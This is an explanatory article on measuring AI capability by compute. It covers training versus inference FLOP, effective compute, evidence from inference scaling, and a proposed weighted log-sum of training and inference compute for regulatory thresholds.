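# Adding inference compute to effective compute: the weighted log-sum of training and inference compute as a proxy for AI capability

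## Training compute, inference compute and effective compute

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the arithmetic that computers perform to train or run a model. The amount of compute roughly tracks what a model can do, so since 2023 regulators have used training compute as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to define and slower to test. But a trained model also uses compute each time it works on a task (inference compute), and it often performs better with more. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, argue that training and inference compute shape a model's capabilities together and need a joint analysis. One proposed joint measure is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute.

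### Operations and orders of magnitude

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. People often confuse FLOP, which measures an amount of work, with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so an A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

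Quantities this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of 100. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which is 0.6 OOMs a year, or one OOM every 20 months.

### Pre-training, post-training and deployment

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and it reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. In post-training, they then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters towards answers that earn a high score. Training compute, written C_tr, is all the computation used in both stages up to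 the model's release.

Pre-training used to account for nearly all training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, which used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they put the post-training share at about 20%, and they say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier. Heim and Koessler had recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little by comparison, a reason that is weaker for models like DeepSeek-R1.

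In deployment, the developer makes the model available for people to use. Each use involves inference, in which the model takes in a prompt and generates an answer token by token, normally with its parameters fixed. Inference compute, C_inf, is the number of FLOP this takes.

### The 6ND and 2N approximations

Two short formulas approximate training and inference compute well enough for most purposes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives them by counting the operations inside a transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models.

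To process one token, the model multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Engineers call this the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4N. Together they make 6N per token. For D training tokens:

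C_tr ≈ 6ND

The rule has lasted. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, uses the same factor of six with a finer count of the operations in each layer. It has also entered official guidance, in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As an example, the European Commission takes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

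C_tr ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is what about 400 A100s would get through in a week at full speed, which real chips do not sustain.

Inference requires only the forward pass, so the same model uses about 2 × 3.8 × 10⁹ = 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token it generates, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP. Training took as much compute as generating ten billion such answers.

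A popular service can reach ten billion answers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write the lifetime compute of a model as 6ND plus 2N times the number of tokens it processes in use, so inference compute overtakes training compute once those tokens exceed 3D. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* states that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several OOMs for widely deployed systems. This total matters for electricity bills and chip demand, but inference compute affects capability mainly through the amount used per task, because answering more questions doesn't make each answer better.

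Both formulas omit most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. In the fuller count by Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted part equals 2N multiplied by n_ctx / (12 d_model), where n_ctx is the number of tokens in context and d_model is the width of the network. Their models processed 1,024 tokens at a time, so the omission hardly mattered. For a network 3,000 units wide, the omitted part grows as large as 2N at 36,000 tokens. The 2N rule is therefore suited to short answers, because it undercounts the compute for long ones. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N has to be the number of parameters in use.

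### Sequential and parallel inference scaling

Inference scaling means improving a model's performance by using more compute on each task. It is older than language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used most of its compute during play, searching more than a hundred million positions a second.

Language models can use more inference compute in two basic ways. In sequential scaling, the model works longer on a single attempt, either by writing out intermediate steps before it answers (a "chain of thought") or by drafting an answer and revising it. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the task many times independently, and one result is selected. This can be the attempt that a scoring procedure rates highest (best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of attempts, not of parameters) or the most common final answer (majority voting).

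Under the 2N rule, one long chain and many short answers can use the same amount of compute. The 3.8-billion-parameter model uses about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write either one chain of 100,000 tokens or 100 separate answers of 1,000 tokens each. Both use two OOMs more compute than a single 1,000-token answer.

However, compute has different effects in one long chain than in many separate attempts. In a long chain, each step can build on the last, but attention makes later tokens take more compute, and an early mistake can carry through. Separate attempts do not pass mistakes to one another, but they need a good method of selection, because one correct answer among a hundred is little use to someone who cannot tell which it is. Hybrids such as tree-of-thought branch into several lines of reasoning, drop the weak ones and extend the rest. In the experiments that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues review,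 branching helped most on harder tasks and with weaker models, while purely sequential methods tended to do better on easier tasks. A figure for C_inf is therefore incomplete without some account of how the system used that compute.

### Why training compute became a proxy for capability

The scientific case rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, and found that it falls as a power of training compute:

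L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each extra OOM of compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. The trends held over more than seven OOMs. This proviso also explains why a single number can do the work of two. Since C_tr is roughly 6ND, and since for a given budget there is a best combination of N and D, a sensible developer's compute budget more or less fixes both. (Later work, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, changed the recommended combination towards smaller models and more data.)

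Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. A model can get steadily better at predicting text without improving at a particular task, then improve at that task abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an example from the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, when scores on an arithmetic test stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute has some value for predicting average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any one of them. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute in regulation, call it only a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect.

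They defend it anyway, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when no model exists to test. Afterwards, anyone with the hardware records can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed it achieved. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one from hardware and one from parameters, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, or 0.15 OOMs. A cloud company can confirm compute usage without seeing the model's design. Evading a compute limit is also partly self-defeating, because a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, other things being equal, whereas a developer can deliberately make a model score low on a benchmark. Since compute costs money, a high limit also spares small firms and universities.

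Large training runs are also hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that these runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and that only a few companies dominate key steps in making those chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Laws have therefore adopted training-compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

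### The older sense of effective compute

Raw FLOP are an imperfect measure of capability because methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to observe this improvement: later models match an earlier capability with less training compute, or they achieve more with the same amount. Researchers correct for it with "effective compute", which in its established sense is raw training FLOP multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. It represents the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some reference year.

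Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the factor from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They took a standard scaling law and multiplied N and D each by a term that grows exponentially with the date, giving "effective" parameters and data. They fitted this law to the models' recorded losses and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and, at threefold a year, would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

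Multiplying by a factor is the same as adding its logarithm, so in OOMs the correction is a simple sum:

log(effective compute) = log(C_tr) + log(algorithm factor)

A threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.5 OOMs to the roughly 0.6 OOMs from growth in raw compute, for a total of about 1.1 OOMs a year. This agrees with *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates that effective compute from pre-training grows more than tenfold a year.

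There may be no single factor to multiply by. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the estimates of Ho and colleagues imply for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The switch to the transformer also gave a larger gain at larger scales. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower, more demanding level. A model's effective compute thus depends on its size and on the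 older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model above 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations, but the dependence on scale appears within the range they tested.

Effective compute also depends on the choice of test. Thomas Larsen notes in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that researchers often measure it by perplexity, a version of loss, and that a chain of thought improves a model's results on tasks without improving its perplexity. An effective-compute figure based on perplexity therefore does not capture this gain. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They set out to measure progress in pre-training and expressly excluded chain-of-thought prompting and search.

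Some authors do include such techniques in the multiplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, also gives a larger growth figure that includes post-training enhancements. But such a multiplier only reflects whether a model has a technique, not how heavily anyone uses it. The 3.8-billion-parameter model has the same effective compute whether it uses 1,000 tokens on a problem or 100,000.

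## Why training compute alone can understate what a system can do

Training compute is a property of the model and does not change after release. But people use a system, which consists of the model, an inference budget, and any tools the developer or user adds.

C_tr can therefore understate what a system can do, or rank two systems in the wrong order. The first error is easier to correct. If every model gained equally from inference, a regulator could lower a training-compute threshold to allow for the gain, and the models above it would still be the most capable. Moving the threshold does not correct a wrong ranking. Suppose model A used 10²⁵ FLOP in training and answers at once, while model B used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reasons at length and scores higher. Any threshold low enough to cover B also covers A, the weaker model.

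### Where the undercount comes from

The most direct cause is that the same weights (the model's trained parameters) perform differently at different inference budgets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes an agent's ability as a function s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time used and s is the score. The score can be the share of a benchmark's tasks the agent solves or its chance of solving a single problem. OpenAI (2026) measured the latter at several levels of inference compute after one of its models disproved a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős. If s(x) flattens early, one score at a reasonable budget is enough for most purposes, but if it keeps rising, the score depends on the budget at which the tester stopped.

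Inference budgets can also rise after release, as tokens get cheaper, developers offer longer reasoning settings, and better software lets agents work for longer without losing track. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP once its users raise inference compute by four OOMs. Users could afford such a large increase by limiting it to a few important tasks. Ord's figures come from a rule of thumb, though, and many techniques stop helping well before four OOMs. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* points out that a safety test run at one fixed budget before release does not describe the model once a company deploys it with a larger budget.

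The third cause is that the post-training that teaches a model to use long reasoning can have a large effect even when it adds little to C_tr. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. Adding 10% raises log(C_tr) by only 0.04. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50% respectively. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed GPT-4o's scores. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, from 10% to 71%.

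This may not last. When Epoch AI wrote, reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. Epoch AI expects this growth to make the plain sum of the two a worse proxy, because a FLOP of reasoning training adds more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. But once developers use a lot of compute for reasoning training, it also noticeably increases C_tr, which has an effect in the other direction.

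### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI's first reasoning models brought inference scaling to wide attention in 2024. They are now several generations old, but their results are still among the simplest illustrations of it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used at test time. In both charts, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with the logarithm of compute.

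On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. o1's training compute, C_tr, is the same in all three cases, which is evidence that training compute alone can understate what a system can do. Going from 74% to 93% took 1,000 times as many samples, but the selection method also changed, so the extra samples may not account for the whole gain. Sampling helped much less on GPQA Diamond, where a majority vote among 64 samples raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

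Three months later ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview version of o3 at two levels of inference compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, on the same 100 non-public puzzles, the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second run used about 172 times as much compute, or 2.2 OOMs, so each OOM added roughly five percentage points. Average use per puzzle rose from 335,000 tokens to 57 million, and the estimated cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. OpenAI had trained this model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which may have raised both scores but doesn't explain the difference between them. Here too, training compute alone understates what the system can do with more inference compute.

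*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. The scores are not comparable with the preview's because OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 is a different model. OpenAI also said that the released version does not offer the preview's level of test-time compute, so the public can have less compute available than a demonstration used.

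### Epoch AI's tenfold estimate

Percentage points on a test are hard to compare with FLOP. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) converts score gains into compute by estimating how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score.

To estimate a reasoning model's "compute-equivalent gain", Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, as a function of training compute. It then used the curve to find the training compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the training compute of the corresponding ordinary model. For o1 at high effort compared with GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about ninefold. Across GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME, Epoch AI concluded that early reasoning models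 gained the equivalent of roughly 10 times the training compute, or one order of magnitude (OOM).

As a check, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the later model is the earlier one plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. Because users can turn 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, Epoch AI could also estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, or roughly threefold each for a tenfold gain. Extended thinking increased the model's output by 10 to 20 times.

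By this estimate, training compute alone understates capability by about one OOM. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning models like o1 probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts, so their C_tr values are almost equal. Training compute alone would also rank some models in the wrong order. An ordinary GPT model with five times GPT-4o's training compute would rank well above o1, but on Epoch AI's curve it would score lower than o1 on GPQA.

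Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and ignored other progress in pre-training, which may make the gain look too small. The three tests also suit reasoning models because their answers are easy to check. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's wider collection showed essentially no improvement. For example, reasoning hardly helped models guess a photograph's location or write fiction. The estimate of one OOM therefore applies to early reasoning models on mathematics and science questions.

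### Agents at several budgets

Studies of agents have since used much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, it was told after each submission whether its answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, its score), and in the other five it got no such feedback. An attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, one to three OOMs above common defaults. When an agent's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model so that the agent could continue.

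The table compares scores at the top of each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the extended budget. The last column gives the gain per OOM.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Increase (OOMs) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 1.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 1.9 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
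| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 0.14 | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.27 | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The usual budget clearly understates what the models can do on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but not on HealthBench, even though the HealthBench budget grew by a factor of 625. The gain on TerminalBench was also small, but the budget increased little there, and all six models were still improving at the limit. For the software tests generally, the measured gain depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 million and 10 million tokens, a range that mostly lies below the starting points in the table.

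The exact gains are uncertain. The FrontierMath figure has a spread of ±11.0 points and is based on 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved once any submission was correct, so their curves could never fall, whereas a user without an answer key might pick a wrong submission. They also took the small-budget scores from the early part of long attempts. METR notes that this matches a separate small-budget run only if the agent does not plan around its remaining budget. An agent working to a 64,000-token limit might have used those tokens better, in which case the true gain is smaller.

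The effect is especially clear in security work. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with the security company Irregular in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. These runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show the trend but too few to measure the success rates precisely.

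AISI has also expressed the gain as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability (80% here), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In AISI's tests, one recent model's horizon on security tasks rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around four hours at 50 million. So 1.3 OOMs more inference compute made the horizon about six times as long, with no change in C_tr. For the strongest models, AISI estimates an increase from about two hours to 14. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its regular series, because a fixed limit keeps horizons measurable and comparable between models.

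Agents with small token budgets fail long tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed grew roughly as human completion time raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. In AISI's tests, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with a budget below 30 million tokens.

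Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, extends this to tasks that would take a person weeks. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and missed only one minor test case. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped this run after 4% of its spending. One of the largest runs took 19 days and cost $2,600. Models may have seen the original programs in training, which could inflate the results, although they also rebuilt several programs that Epoch AI's check for memorisation had cleared.

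Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons for rising inference costs. Models complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and models use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second is inference scaling, so a large bill on a long task is not always evidence of it. The gotree run's $251 bill mainly reflects the size of the job, since it is far less than weeks of an engineer's pay. The AISI comparisons are better evidence that extra compute raises performance, because they hold the tasks constant and vary only the budget.

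### Whether training compute still ranks models correctly

The agent studies show that training compute can understate what a system can do. They provide little evidence on whether it ranks systems in the wrong order, which requires comparing pairs of models, because they compare budgets or successive releases rather than models with known training compute. Epoch AI's article on the tenfold gain mentions AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, on which o1 and the smaller o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute. GPT-5, a later and generally stronger model, also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Caparelli Piochi notes that DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, matched o1's reported results while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

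Inference explains only part of these cases, because better data and training methods also help a model do more with less training compute. The comparison of R1 with o1 is especially weak evidence about inference, since both models reason at length. Caparelli Piochi cites a cleaner case, in which small models with extended reasoning beat models fourteen times larger that ran at standard settings. Ranking these models by size gives the wrong order because the smaller ones use more inference compute.

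Defenders of training compute can reply that this comparison is uneven and that more heavily trained models still tend to lead at equal budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found such a lead across several benchmarks. More inference can also widen a lead. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets because they solve harder tasks more reliably, while the two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath. Epoch AI criticizes current compute metrics but expects the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the developers who use the most compute. It adds that a compute metric may only need to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, which is easier than predicting each model's capability.

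This reply answers the misranking objection well when models have similar inference budgets. In practice, those budgets can differ by several orders of magnitude, and C_tr contains no information about them. The reply also doesn't address the problem that training compute can understate capability. Even if training compute ranked every model correctly, a model just below a legal threshold could, with a large enough inference budget, reach the capability that the threshold was meant to catch.

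## The formula and why it uses logarithms

One way to close this gap is to put inference compute into the measure itself. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a way to do this near the end of their paper, in a passage on forecasting capabilities. They observe that the EU's AI Act and some US investment rules look only at training compute, and they suggest a weighted sum of two logarithms as a better approximation:

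C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

Here a and b are positive weights. With base-ten logarithms, each term counts orders of magnitude. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula "straightforward, albeit imperfect". They give no values for a and b and do not test how well the score ranks real models. Their paper, published in a Royal Society journal in February 2026, is mainly about a theoretical model of inference, and the formula takes up one line.

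### Ord's version and the relative weight

Toby Ord had already given a version with a number in it, in the February 2025 essay for Forethought:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

Ord offered this formula as a rule of thumb for a scenario in which pre-training stalls near the level of GPT-4 and most new compute goes into running models. The formula expresses the capability of an inference-scaled model in units of pre-training compute. The weight of 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from earlier studies. Ord also warned against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit of inference depends on the task, users can choose how much compute to use on each task, and the compute moves from one training run to every use of the model.

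The two formulas look different because Ord's "OOMs of inference" need a starting point. Every model uses some inference compute, so the rule only makes sense if it counts OOMs above some normal amount per task, the reference budget (C_ref). To get from one formula to the other, first divide by a:

C_OOM / a = log(C_tr) + (b/a) log(C_inf)

Then split the inference term into the reference budget and whatever exceeds it:

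C_OOM / a = log(C_tr) + (b/a) log(C_inf / C_ref) + (b/a) log(C_ref)

The last term is the same for every system. Without it, the right-hand side is Ord's rule with b/a = 0.7, except that Ord counts only pre-training compute, whereas C_tr includes all training compute.

Dividing every score by the same positive number or subtracting the same constant from each doesn't change their order, so rankings depend only on the relative weight, b/a. The reference budget matters when someone compares a score with a fixed number, such as a legal threshold. At a relative weight of 0.7, choosing a reference budget ten times smaller raises every score by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

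The relative weight can decide a close comparison. Suppose again that model A was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and the more capable model B with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that B uses ten times as much inference compute per task as A. With A's usage as the reference budget, A scores 25. At a relative weight of 0.7, B scores 24.5 + 0.7 = 25.2 and correctly ranks first. At 0.4, B scores 24.9 and ranks second. The order changes at about 0.52, which is inside Ord's range.

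### Ord's example

Ord's example of a model that outgrows a threshold starts with 10²⁴ FLOP of training and adds four OOMs of inference:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The result is 10^26.8, or about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. Reaching 10²⁷ exactly would take about 19,000 times the reference budget instead of 10,000 times. This rounding is small compared with the uncertainty in the weight, since weights of 0.5 and 1 would give 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP for the same four OOMs, a hundredfold difference.

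Ord later revised the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The revision keeps the example but replaces the formula with an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. It also notes that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The figure of 10²⁷ is therefore best read as what the model could match if its inference method kept working over the whole increase in inference.

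### Why adding raw FLOP fails

A simpler measure would add the two amounts of compute directly, as C_tr + C_inf. The trouble is that they differ enormously in size. A model with 100 billion active parameters that uses 100,000 tokens on a task needs, by the 2N rule,

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

If training took 10²⁵ FLOP, the task adds one part in 500 million. If the model uses 1,000 times as many tokens, or 100 million, which is twice the largest budget in AISI's security tests, the task takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still only one part in 500,000. Attention would add to this, but far too little to matter. The logarithm of the plain sum rises only from 25 to 25.000001, whereas the log-sum measure with Ord's weight rises by 2.1.

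Multiplying inference compute by a large constant before adding it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each FLOP of inference counts as much as 10⁸ FLOP of training. The 100,000-token task then counts as 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the training compute. But the longer task counts as 2 × 10²⁷, so cutting training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the total by less than half a percent. A plain sum is sensitive to both inputs only when they are similar in size. With logarithms, a tenfold change in a given input changes the score by the same amount at every scale.

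A plain sum of training and inference compute is useful for measuring the total compute a system uses over its lifetime, but it barely changes with the amount used on a single problem. Ord points out that a model could generate trillions of tokens for one question before the total changed much.

### The product form and its assumptions

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities and taking the logarithm of the result:

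a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf) = log(C_tr^a × C_inf^b)

Ranking systems by C_OOM therefore means ranking them by the product C_tr^a × C_inf^b. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function and use it to describe how output depends on capital and labour. The same proportional increase in an input always has the same proportional effect on the product, whatever the starting amount. For example, increasing inference compute tenfold multiplies the product by 10^b, whether the increase is from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP or from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. The product also falls to zero if either input does, which is sensible because a model must be both trained and run to be useful.

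The formula also gives the equal-capability curves, the combinations of training and inference with the same score. Holding C_OOM fixed and solving for inference gives

log(C_inf) = constant − (a/b) log(C_tr)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −a/b. With a relative weight of 0.7 the slope is about −1.43, so a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 27 times the inference compute to reach the same capability. The lines for different capability levels are parallel. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues plotted such curves from a simulation and found them roughly straight, consistent with earlier experiments on the board game Hex.

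Using the formula means accepting three assumptions:

- Constant returns per OOM: an extra OOM of inference is worth b/a OOMs of training, whether it is the first or the sixth.
- No interaction: an extra OOM of inference is worth the same to a weak model as to a strong one.
- Unlimited substitution: enough inference can make up for any shortage of training.

A benchmark score can flatten near 100% even with constant returns. The score can be any rising function of C_OOM, including an S-shaped one, as long as the exchange rate between training and inference compute stays the same.

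The assumption of unlimited substitution is the hardest to believe when taken literally. A model with ten million parameters and 17 billion training tokens uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP in training. At a relative weight of 0.7, ten extra OOMs of inference compute would make it as capable as a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. This is implausible because inference scaling often plateaus. The formula can still be useful if its assumptions hold roughly for the models and budgets that a regulator needs to compare.

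Training and inference compute are also not independent. As Ord explains, the standard way to increase training compute by one OOM is to add half an OOM of parameters and half an OOM of data. If the number of tokens per task stays the same, the extra parameters also raise C_inf by half an OOM, so with a relative weight of 0.7 on C_inf, the score rises by 1.35 instead of 1. Comparing two models at equal tokens is therefore different from comparing them at equal inference compute, and a weight estimated one way will be wrong for the other.

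### Why returns might be logarithmic

Logarithms keep the larger input from swamping the smaller one. There is also reason to think they describe how performance grows with compute.

Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, each of which a given model solves once it has enough inference compute. The easiest takes 10¹² FLOP and the hardest 10¹⁷, with 20 tasks in each OOM between them. Raising the budget from 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP solves 20 more tasks, and so does raising it from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, although the second increase takes 10,000 times as much extra compute. The share of tasks solved rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

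share solved = (log C_inf − log C_min) / (log C_max − log C_min)

C_min and C_max are the amounts of compute required for the easiest and hardest tasks. The slope depends on how far apart these amounts are. Here they are five OOMs apart, so each OOM of compute adds 20 percentage points. If they were ten OOMs apart, each OOM would add 10 points.

This argument predates reasoning models. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt applied it to fields with many dissimilar problems, such as research and industrial innovation, and found support in data on drug approvals and the history of research. Cotton-Barratt had earlier argued that for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the expected benefit is often roughly proportional to the logarithm of the resources plus a constant. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten units of work or ten thousand, the amount needed is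 about equally likely to fall in each OOM in between, so each OOM adds about the same chance of success.

An article from the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research project, points out two limits to this argument. First, difficulty can't be evenly distributed over an unlimited range, because the probabilities would not add up to one. Second, some tasks combine an uncertain part with a large, predictable one. If the predictable part takes 1,000 units of work, no smaller budget can succeed, and the total difficulty may cluster just above 1,000, making returns far from logarithmic. An AI agent faces such a task when it has to read a large body of code before it can fix a bug.

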